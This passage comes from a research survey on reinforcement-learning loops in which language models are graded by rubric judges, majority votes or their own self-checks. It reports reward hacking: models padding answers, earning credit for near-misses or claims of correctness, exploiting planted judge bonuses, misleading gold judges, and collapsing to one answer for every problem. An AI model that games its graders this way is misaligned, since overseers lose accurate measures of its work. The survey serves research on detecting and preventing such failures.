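| Implicit content counted as stated | 34.6% | Mild anemia is normal in pregnancy (no cause given) |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | Pregnancy changes the blood |

The most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting one required element when the criterion asked for two. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both. They also barely changed between subjects or over training.

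This suggests that as training went on, the models produced more of the near-misses that the judge had accepted from the start, rather than discovering a new kind of trick. The result resembles Zhang's experiments on short Python tasks in that respect, except that the share of false positives stayed flat there. One reason for the difference may be that touching briefly on many topics can earn credit on almost any rubric. Responses in the weak medical run grew to 4.1 times their original length.

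The stable proportions are weaker evidence than they look because the categories are broad. GPT-5.4 described each mistake in one sentence and a smaller model sorted the descriptions, so new ways of misleading the judge could have appeared within a category without changing the proportions.

Better instructions alone may not solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had already told every judge to mark a criterion as unmet if any part was missing, except where the criterion only offered examples, but the judges applied this rule leniently.

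### Checks outside the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor on the panel, graded the responses. The weak-judge model improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about 19% of its gain (the paper's text gives 25%, which does not match its scores). The strong-judge model reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The self-internalization gap, a separate signal calculated from the models' own probabilities, also peaked in the middle of the weak-judge runs.

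Another check compared the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. On macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3. The strong judge scored just over 80 in both subjects, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. By the experts' standard, the panel is therefore only about 3 to 7 points better than the weak judge. The panel members also agreed with one another on at least 95% of criteria, so they may share habits that experts don't have. The exploitation rate is best read as disagreement with a better grader, and an expert might have accepted some of the criteria it counts as errors.

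### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the responses of the medical model trained with the strong judge with those of the untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without them.

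The ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost ground.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% to things it should avoid, such as false statements. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than anticipating every way it could be wrong or bloated. During training, the share of wanted content that responses included rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while success at avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average length rose from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. These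 are correlations, and the researchers did not train a model on more balanced rubrics to see whether the damage would disappear.

There is some reason to discount the comparison, because the judges without rubrics were still instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That may be sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the style that training had encouraged.

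Even so, comparing the two judges separates the effect of judge errors from that of an incomplete rubric, which the reward alone can't do. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. The better judge therefore removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths in science. The remaining decline reflects the incomplete rubric and the strong judge's own errors.

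The game-writing filter of Zhou and colleagues had a similar gap, since it did not check whether games followed the brief. A reference check that uses the same rule as the filter cannot detect this gap. HealthBench has the same limitation to some degree, because it also grades with a rubric. The strong-judge model's HealthBench score rose by about half, yet judges without rubrics rated its answers to the same questions slightly lower than the untrained model's (4.41 against 4.64).

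### The same pattern in other experiments

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a larger divergence. Like Mahmoud and colleagues, they used RubricHub rubrics and GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and both teams included researchers at Scale AI, so the work is closer to a replication than to an independent test. They trained Qwen3 models and graded them every 20 steps on outside benchmarks, using both the training judge and a stronger "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

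With the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On research questions, the gold score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

Yang and colleagues also measured the overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. At step 600 on the medical questions, it was 41.5%. The training judge accepted 87.7% of criteria, so the gold judge rejected nearly half of those it accepted. The opposite error, where the training judge rejects a criterion that the gold judge accepts, never exceeded 3.1%. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late response to the research questions reached the length limit.

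A constant bias in the gold judge could not produce this pattern, because it would shift the whole curve without bending it downward. A gold judge that became less accurate as the responses changed could produce it. A gold judge can also err in the other direction and hide a decline. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained with reasoning judges learned to produce responses that misled the gold judge as well.

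Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided some of this uncertainty by planting a known flaw, a bonus of 0.5 added to the judge's score whenever a response had a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model came to exploit the bonus while the score without it stalled or fell, with exploitation beginning anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

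The planted flaws sometimes did severe damage. A model trained on HealthBench without one improved from 42.8 to 47.4, while a model trained with a bonus for self-praise fell to 36.1. Models trained with bonuses for certain words or for blessings ended slightly above their starting point, at 44.4 and 43.2.

Features that often appeared in good responses spread sooner, within about 70 to 120 steps, while self-praise, which appeared more often in poor ones, took more than 450. This fits the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, in which phrases associated with good work spread along with it. These runs show that a fixed flaw in a judge is enough to cause a growing divergence. They are weaker evidence about partial credit, because the bonus rewarded something unrelated to the criteria.

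### Credit without the required content

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) studied extreme near-misses, where the required content is missing altogether. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. A criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines vary by region, but the judge gives full credit.

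To see how common such awards are, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In a control, the editor deleted general statements and kept the required content, and the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. The deletions therefore had some effect, but most of the credit did not depend on the required content being there. (The editor may have missed some of that content, which would make the judges look worse than they are.)

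When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with either judge, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. Credit for missing content persisted throughout training, but they do not report that it grew steadily.

Judges can also give a response credit for asserting that it is correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that scored well partly for this reason. When the researchers told the judge to quote supporting text and not to reward such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though some of that drop may come from stricter grading in general. After 600 training steps, all eight responses had received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score could no longer distinguish between responses to those prompts.

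Fan and Yoon propose a stricter rule for giving credit. The judge scores whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the available evidence supports it. The lowest of these scores sets the credit. Removing these evidence checks from their full method lowered results by 1.22 points on hard HealthBench questions and 2.59 points on a test with dental X-rays.

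Their full method also deliberately changes the filter's rule by rewriting unclear criteria between training stages. For example, it might replace "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location." To keep the rule from loosening, it accepts a revision only if agreement with a reference panel improves and a separate review finds the original requirement intact. The method beat ordinary GRPO in every comparison, but with a single training run for each. On hard HealthBench questions, the variant Dr. GRPO slightly outperformed the method with one of the three models.

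### Changing which criteria count

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of each prompt's criteria at each training step, without changing the judge or the rubric itself. At least three criteria always remain, and the same ones count for every response to a prompt, so the comparison between responses stays fair. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only on the steps when that criterion counts.

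The mathematics gives a reason to expect this to help. Let a response's lead be the amount by which its weighted score exceeds its group's average, and let d be the part of the lead that comes from one criterion. If each criterion is ignored with probability f, then

average lead = (1 − f) × full lead,

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (sum of d² over all criteria).

GRPO's standardization cancels the factor of 1 − f, so on average the method favors the same responses as before. The method mainly adds noise, and it adds more when a lead depends on one criterion. Suppose f is 50% and a response leads by 4 points. If the lead comes from a single criterion, it is either 4 or 0 on each step, with a standard deviation of 2. If it comes equally from four criteria, the standard deviation is 1. Broad improvements therefore give a steadier signal than a single exploited criterion, though the researchers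 present this only as a possible explanation.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions | Criteria ignored | Best gold score | Late gold score | Overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medical | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Research | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
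| Research | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

The method slows the decline but does not stop it. On the research questions, the gold score fell by 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method. Ignoring 60% of the medical criteria gave worse results than ignoring none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

Many rubrics also repeat the same requirement in different words. If three criteria are near-duplicates and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. A second version of the method groups similar criteria and leaves out each group as a whole, so all three are left out half the time. This version raised late gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

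Most of these comparisons rest on one run each. Yang and colleagues repeated only one run, with a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, and the two late gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the 1.9-point medical gain in the table or any gain from grouping. The 7-point gain on research questions is more convincing.

### Judges that did not lead training astray

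A judge's accuracy before training does not reliably predict how well a model will learn from it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that changing only the judge, with the rubric fixed, meaningfully changes the trained model. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, compared 12 judges on medical, legal and financial rubrics and found that the most accurate judges did not always produce the best models. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 on HealthBench after training with Grok 4.20 as judge and 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B, even though GPT-OSS-20B agreed more closely with the reference judges. Training with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B gave a score of 0.45, nearly as high as with Grok. Very weak judges did cause harm, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with one of them ended well below its starting score.

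These results are compatible with a growing exploitation rate under a weak judge. Plesner and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy on a fixed set of responses, so they could not see whether errors became more common as the trained model changed. Under GRPO, a judge that overscores every response to a prompt by the same amount does little damage, while one that overscores responses using a particular shortcut can be harmful even if it makes fewer errors overall. Since the reference judges used the same rubrics, problems caused by an incomplete rubric could not show up in the final scores.

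In the clearest counterexample, *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a judge that never saw the answer key. The reward for each solution was the judge's estimate of the probability that the final answer was correct. The researchers had calibrated the judge on 1,024 graded answers from other models, so that answers it rated at 80% would be right about 80% of the time, and then left it unchanged.

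Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% reached by training with the answer key. However, calibration may not explain the lack of drift, because a more ordinary judge built on the same underlying model underestimated accuracy by 0.09 to 0.13 and did not start overestimating it either.

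Other features of the experiment could explain the stability. A final answer in mathematics is right or wrong, so a solution can't earn credit for partly meeting a criterion, and a longer one can't earn more by covering extra topics. The judge was also far larger than the model it trained. And 100 steps may be too few to show a change, since the gold score in Yang and colleagues' experiment did not peak until about step 240.

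The judge was less reliable on problems that the model usually failed. In a separate 50-step run on such problems, the judge's average estimate was 0.28, while true accuracy was 0.17. This run also deliberately gave partial credit of up to half a point, based on how far a solution got before its first error. Wrong answers earned 0.41 on average and correct ones 0.73. The model still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for a model trained on the same problems with the answer key.

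Throughout this run, the judge rated 9% to 10% of wrong answers as more likely right than wrong, which is consistent with a constant leak. But it rated only 65% of correct answers that way, and correct answers were rare. By the formula used earlier for rejection sampling, about 42% of the answers with that rating would have been wrong.

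## Loops in which the model judges its own work

The rubric judges described above were separate models that stayed the same throughout training. In other loops, the model in training decides which of its own attempts succeeded. Every update to the model then also changes the filter, so an attempt that failed in one round may pass in the next.

### How a vote becomes a label

The most common method is majority voting, which suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can easily compare final answers. The model attempts a question several times, and the most common final answer becomes the label, which the loop treats as correct. Attempts that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. A reinforcement-learning update then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The next time the question comes up, the updated model's attempts determine a new label. The method relies on correct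 attempts agreeing and wrong attempts producing different answers.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12. The model answers 12 in 40% of its attempts, 10 in 35%, and gives other answers in the rest. With enough attempts, 12 would get the most votes, but with only eight, 10 gets more votes than 12 about 36% of the time. Suppose 10 wins the first vote and keeps winning, and each update doubles the odds of the winning answer.

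| | Attempts that answer 12 (correct) | Attempts that answer 10 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 35% |
| After one update | 30% | 52% |
| After two updates | 20% | 68% |
| After three updates | 12% | 81% |

After the first update, 10 is the most likely winner of each later vote. An attempt that answers 10 would usually have failed before training and now usually passes, so the rule for passing this question has changed. If the model had preferred 10 from the beginning, the label would already have been wrong, and training would have amplified that mistake without changing the rule.

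Theoretical work on majority voting mostly describes that kind of amplification. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a proof that training drives the model's most likely answer toward a probability of 1, whether or not the answer is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for the most that one update can do. If p is the winning answer's share of attempts, then

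new share ≤ p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. They prove that the share converges to 1 if every update raises it and the winning answer never changes. To check this, they trained on one problem at a time with 1,024 attempts per vote. On four problems, the winner's share rose from between 7% and 15% to about 99% within 50 steps, and the winner stayed the same.

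If the winning answer to a question stays the same, so does the correctness of its label. The theorem therefore can't explain a loop whose labels get worse on the same questions, because that requires winning answers to change.

### Early gains, then one answer to everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote, with 16 problems per step and 32 attempts at each. They then compared it with the same model trained on an answer key, testing both on contest problems that neither had trained on. Voting worked about as well as the answer key when the training problems came from MATH, a standard collection, or from past rounds of the AIME, an American competition.

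The third training set was harder, with 17,398 competition problems from the DAPO dataset, which shares its name with the training algorithm mentioned earlier. At first, test accuracy rose as fast as it did in training with the answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice the untrained model's accuracy and three quarters of the level eventually reached with the answer key. Then it collapsed, just as the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with 1 and some incoherent text.

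Answering 1 to every problem is easier than solving hard ones, and it maximizes this reward because identical answers always match the vote. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also led to collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO but not on MATH.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes two attempts by a model that answered 0 even though its reasoning was correct. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, had completed 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it worked out the correct amount, 68.4 grams. On another question, it derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel. It still gave 0 as its final answer to both. Both attempts received full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0, and an attempt that gave the correct answer would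 have received none.

In these cases, the rule for success clearly changes during training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) measures this more directly. It tracked how often the majority vote was right while three Qwen models trained on MATH, and accuracy fell sharply under ordinary majority voting. The questions stayed the same throughout, so harder tasks can't explain the fall. Voting accuracy stayed stable under the paper's own method, which also uses votes on reworded versions of the questions.

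Shafayat and colleagues also tried fixed labels. They had the untrained model vote once on every problem, stored the results, and trained against them. Many of the stored labels were wrong, yet training was far more stable and reached about the same accuracy as fresh voting. With stored labels, a model that always answers 1 is rewarded only on problems whose label is 1. This comparison is the best evidence that the changing labels contribute to the collapse, beyond the harm that wrong labels do on their own.

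Freezing the judge doesn't always help, though. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that scored attempts by self-certainty, a measure of how confidently the model predicts each next word. The model learned to exploit a frozen copy of the scorer near step 100, while a scorer that changed with the model kept working for 150 steps, although it collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. Unlike a stored label, which applies to only one question, a frozen scorer can have a weakness that the model can exploit on every question, as the keyword checkers did in the arithmetic experiments.

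### What a fall in reward accuracy means

Gupta and Joshi also report that reward accuracy in one majority-vote run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. The figures come from He and colleagues, who in their standard setup trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 DAPO problems. Each step used 64 problems with eight attempts at each, so 260 steps is close to one pass through the data. On three sets of contest problems, the self-trained model did about as well early on as a model trained on the true answers, but then declined.

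Reward accuracy, the share of attempts that get the reward they deserve, can be much higher than label accuracy, the share of questions on which the majority vote is right. Rewards are wrong only when the label is wrong, and then only for attempts that match the label, which should have failed, and for correct attempts, which should have passed. The remaining attempts give other wrong answers and rightly earn nothing. Gupta and Joshi cite an early majority-vote study in which only 37% of labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of rewards were.

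This matters for interpreting the fall to 0.48, because it could have happened without any label changing. Suppose 48% of labels are right throughout. On the other questions, 30% of attempts initially match the wrong label and 8% are correct, so 62% of rewards there are right. Overall reward accuracy is then

0.48 + 0.52 × 0.62 = 0.80.

If training makes the model so consistent that every attempt matches its label, all the rewards on those questions become wrong, and overall accuracy falls to 0.48. These proportions are invented, but they show that the survey's figures alone are not evidence of a moving rule, because the figures also fit a model that has only become more certain of answers it already preferred.

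The more complete collapses are stronger evidence. Reward accuracy can't be lower than label accuracy, so if it falls below 1%, fewer than 1% of labels are right. That is the threshold He and colleagues use to define collapse, and seven models reached it after 14 to 195 steps under settings chosen to speed up the process. A model whose votes were right on even a modest share of problems at the start must have changed many of its labels to get there. A shift toward harder problems is an unlikely explanation because all the problems came from the same collection.

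He and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by adjusting the training settings, but combining the most stable settings only postponed it to around step 1,000, or about four passes through the data. Larger votes brought it on sooner. With 32 attempts per problem the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass. A larger vote is less likely to pick an answer by luck, so unlucky votes like the one in the example are probably not the main cause. The researchers attribute the faster collapse to larger votes strengthening the push toward agreement.

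Reward accuracy depended heavily on the starting model. It was near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed above 0.8 for another 1.5B model that had already been trained on worked reasoning. Across the seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key.

Rewards that measure confidence directly, without a vote, also failed, but in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer. Every extra word lowers that product, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the whole text. Repetition is easy to predict and lowers that average, so the model learned to pad its answers with it.

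### Why wrong labels do little harm at first

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why these loops work even though so many labels are wrong. All questions share one set of weights, and each update is the sum of the changes computed from each question in the batch. In a batch of 64 or more, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the effect of wrong labels depends on whether the mistakes on many questions push the model in the same direction.

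Researchers computed two updates from the same attempts for each of five models, one using majority votes as labels and one using true answers. They then measured the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After a correction for sampling noise, the cosine was about 1 for all five models. The mistakes in the majority-vote labels were specific to each question and largely canceled out, while the correct labels pushed in a shared direction.

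On one model, they also corrupted the true rewards in two ways. Flipping 20% of rewards at random left the update's direction intact. Flipping 20% by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, cut the update's cosine with the right direction to 0.29. When the rule flipped about 30%, the cosine fell to −0.13, meaning the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. Like the experiments with fixed checkers, this suggests that errors do the most harm when they follow a pattern that holds across tasks.

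Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of reward. They tested it on 500 held-out MATH problems, taking the most common of 64 answers to each.

| | Votes that are right |
|---|---|
| Before training | 74.7% |
| After training on majority votes | 77.2% |
| After training on true answers | 84.5% |

The model's votes improved at first, even on questions it had not trained on. The majority was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems before training, and right on 13 of those afterward. Only 4.4% of the majorities that had been right became wrong. This improvement also changed the rule, but toward a better standard.

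The same runs showed early signs of trouble. In the majority-vote run, the gap between the reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while in the run with true answers it stayed at 0.09 to 0.10. The mistakes at successive steps also leaned slightly in the same direction, so they added up a little faster than random errors would. Twenty steps is far too few to reach the collapses described above. But answering 1 to everything is an extreme case of an error shared by every question, and once a model starts doing that, the mistakes would no longer cancel.

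The number of training questions affects whether the model collapses. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of different sizes and saw no collapse with 32 or 128 questions, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. On a small set, the model can settle on a separate answer for each question, after which every attempt earns the same reward and learning stops. A large set keeps supplying new questions, which favors a single answer that works for all of them.

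In an extreme test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps none of the labels were right, yet the model improved on two sets of contest problems. The model was rewarded for agreeing on wrong answers, so the gain must have come from something more general, such as a more consistent way of working. Low label accuracy is therefore not a reliable sign that the model is getting worse.

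Average accuracy can also hide losses. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey pooled results from three models. After majority-vote training, the models no longer solved 21.6% of problems and newly solved only 0.7%, while average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. This can happen when a model becomes more reliable on problems it usually solves and stops producing correct answers to those it solved only occasionally. The survey reports that a small amount of outside checking recovers most of what these loops lose.

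### Loops that also write their own questions

In self-play, the model writes the questions as well as the answers, so both the tasks and the labels change between rounds. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to models that read images. Two copies of one model take turns learning. The questioner looks at a picture and writes a question about it, and the reasoner answers several times and takes a majority vote. If c is the share of votes for the winning answer, the questioner earns

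1 − |2c − 1|,

minus a penalty for repeating itself. This reward is highest when exactly half the answers agree, so the questioner learns to write questions that the reasoner is unsure about. The reasoner then trains on questions for which c is between 25% and 75%.

To see how the labels changed, the researchers had each round's questioner write questions about the same 200 images and had every version of the reasoner answer them. Another language model estimated which labels were correct. The table shows percentages.

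| Questions from | Untrained model | Reasoner, round 1 | Reasoner, round 2 | Reasoner, round 3 | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 39.0 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 49.0 | 72 |
| Round 2 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 44.0 | 47.5 | 65 |
| Round 3 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 45.0 | 61 |

Label accuracy fell by 11 points in two rounds. Huang and colleagues found a similar decline in 2025 with R-Zero, a self-play method for text that *VisPlay* builds on. R-Zero's label accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

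The *VisPlay* table can be used to check how much of the fall in label accuracy came from harder questions. Each column follows one unchanging model, whose accuracy drops by 3 or 4 points between the first and third sets of questions. That looks too small to explain an 11-point fall in label accuracy, but the two measures are on different scales. The questioner aims for questions on which the winning answer gets only about half the votes, so when a label changes from right to wrong, the share of correct attempts on that question falls by much less than 100 percentage points.

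For example, suppose half of all attempts are correct when the vote is right, and a tenth are correct when it is wrong. With 72% of labels right, average accuracy is 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.1, or 38.8%, close to the 39.0% in the first row. With 61% of labels right, it is 34.4%. The 11-point fall in label accuracy therefore corresponds to a drop of about 4 points in average accuracy, roughly what the table shows for models that did not change. Harder questions could explain most or all of the decline.

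Each row of the table uses the same questions throughout, and later reasoners do better on all three sets, by 9 or 10 points over the untrained model. There is no sign that the reasoner got worse at the original tasks. Comparing the votes of all the reasoners on one set of questions would test directly whether the rule moved, since the accuracy of single attempts can improve while votes do not. The samples are also small. If there was one question per image, the 11-point fall is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, but the drop of 3 or 4 points within a column could easily be chance.

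*VisPlay* is therefore evidence that the share of correct labels fell, but only weak evidence that the rule for judging success changed. Despite this fall, the smallest model's average score on outside benchmarks rose from 30.6 to 47.3 over three rounds, although more than two fifths of the gain came from a single test with yes-or-no questions.

Labels need not get worse as tasks get harder, if the model improves quickly enough or the loop selects its questions well. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, difficulty and label accuracy rose together. Selection also helped Shafayat and colleagues, whose model kept improving for three passes through the data without collapsing when they trained it on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. They could find those problems without an answer key by choosing the ones with the most lopsided votes.

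Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, add a related filter to self-play. Like *VisPlay*, their method keeps questions of medium difficulty, but it also requires the winning answer to have a clear lead over the runner-up. If the lead had to be at least two to one, a question with votes split 45% to 15% would stay, but one split 45% to 40% would drop out, because another sample of answers might easily reverse the result. This removes labels that depend on luck, but it can't remove labels on which the model is consistently wrong.

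Their method also keeps a list of the model's recurring mistakes, compiled by a separate language model, and asks for questions that target them. It marks a weakness as mastered when the model's answers to those questions mostly agree with one another, without checking that they are correct. A consistently wrong model would therefore pass, and would then get less practice on that weakness. The weakness can return to the list if the answers start to disagree again, but not if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Even so, across nine benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% with this method and 53.8% with R-Zero, up from 50.0% before training. Those scores don't show how much of the advantage over R-Zero came from better labels, because the two methods also generate different questions.

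### One model as writer and judge

Voting works only when a program can match the answers, which rules out essays and most advice. For *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues instead had one model write several responses to each prompt and score them out of five. They then trained it with DPO on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scored responses. The judge therefore changed every round, and over those few rounds its standard moved slightly closer to the human one, with its agreement with people's rankings of a fixed set of responses rising from about 79% to 82%.

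*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added a third role, in which the model judged its own judgments and trained on the better ones. As training went on, the scores it gave its responses moved closer to the maximum of five, which made further progress hard to detect. Either better responses or a more generous judge would produce this pattern. Having each version of the judge score the same saved responses would separate the two explanations.

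As with the rubric judges, general leniency does little harm as long as the ranking of responses stays the same. It becomes a problem once several responses reach the maximum score, because the scores no longer distinguish them.

A simpler version of the idea works on tasks where checking is easier than solving. He, Zuo and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 is a solution. Finding a solution can take many tries, but checking one takes a single calculation. The model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether the solution was correct, and its verdict served as the reward. A program also scored every solution so that the researchers could measure the verdicts' accuracy.

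In one experiment, two small Qwen models trained on 4,000 puzzles. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the model began to find solutions that its own checking wrongly accepted. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled somewhat above 0.5, while the true success rate kept rising. Both models ended well ahead of versions trained to be confident in their answers. This result differs from the majority-vote collapses, probably because an arithmetic check depends on the solution itself, and agreeing with earlier attempts doesn't make a wrong sum correct.

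The temporary drop could have come from a more lenient judge or from more convincing mistakes by the writer. The results don't show which, because the same changing model played both roles and the researchers did not have later versions grade earlier solutions. The model's skill at following instructions also mattered. A version already trained to follow instructions started above 60% accuracy and passed 80% with either of two wordings of the checking prompt, whereas the base model learned successfully with only one.

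## How to detect that a filter has become easier to satisfy

A rising pass rate can mean that the model has improved or that the filter accepts more failures. Suppose a filter accepts every correct attempt, and its pass rate climbs from 60% to 80%. If it never accepts a failure, the model's success rate has risen from 60% to 80%. But the pass rate would also climb from 60% to 80% if half the attempts were correct all along and the filter went from accepting 20% of failures to accepting 60%. Any other measure that depends on the filter's decisions has the same ambiguity.

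### True error and the error a checker sees

Rajput and colleagues measured how large the difference can get. In their cost-saving setup, a small model (the student) answers school mathematics questions, and a larger model checks each answer. The checker has the question and the student's reasoning but not the answer key. Users receive the accepted answers. A teacher model replaces the rejected ones, and the student trains on the replacements. The researchers used the answer key only to measure true errors.

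With Qwen2.5-7B as the student and GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the checker's estimate of the error rate in delivered answers stayed near 3% in every round. The true error rate ranged from 14% to 32%, while an untrained copy of the student stayed near 13%. Training had made the student worse, but the checker's estimate didn't reflect this. Answers the checker had already accepted were counted as correct, so only the teacher's replacements could count as errors.

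This was a single training run, though the gap is too large to be chance. More importantly, the student trained on corrections of rejected answers, whereas self-training usually uses accepted ones, and no version of the loop improved the student with any teacher. Rajput and colleagues attribute this to training on the hardest examples, written in another model's style, which eventually broke the student's answer format. The experiment therefore shows that a checker can hide a decline, but not how near-misses would build up in a loop that improves the student.

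### An unchanged checker accepts more errors from a stronger model

Rajput and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check answers from untrained students of six sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest student (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from one with 14 billion parameters (95% interval 44% to 66%). The rates for the three largest students were too close to tell apart. So the same checker was in effect more lenient toward stronger students.

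Some of this rise may come from the questions. A stronger student fails on fewer and harder ones, and if the answer key contains mistakes, a larger share of the answers marked wrong will actually be right. Zhou and colleagues' study of 15 judges, described near the start of this report, reduced the first problem by using only problems that every model sometimes got wrong for this comparison. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend, in general knowledge and logical reasoning as well as mathematics.

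This is probably because weaker models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a strong model that overlooks a case early on reasons consistently from there. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface errors, and it found fewer in the work of stronger models.

A developer therefore needs to test a filter on the generator's own errors and repeat the test during training. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the test must use these errors because a verifier can be excellent on random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. A test done only before training can also mislead. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the one-sided tolerance accepted fewer wrong answers before training but still produced the worse model.

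Both comparisons of student strength used different models rather than one model over successive rounds. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost every published error rate was measured on a fixed set of outputs. They regard a rise in errors during training as a hypothesis for checkers that use an answer key or tests.

A stronger checker accepts fewer wrong answers, but it can also reject correct ones. On harder mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini accepted between 5% and 9%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which means it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones.

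### The error floor

If a loop trains only on the errors its checker catches, nothing directly corrects the errors the checker accepts. Rajput and colleagues therefore predict that the error rate will level off near

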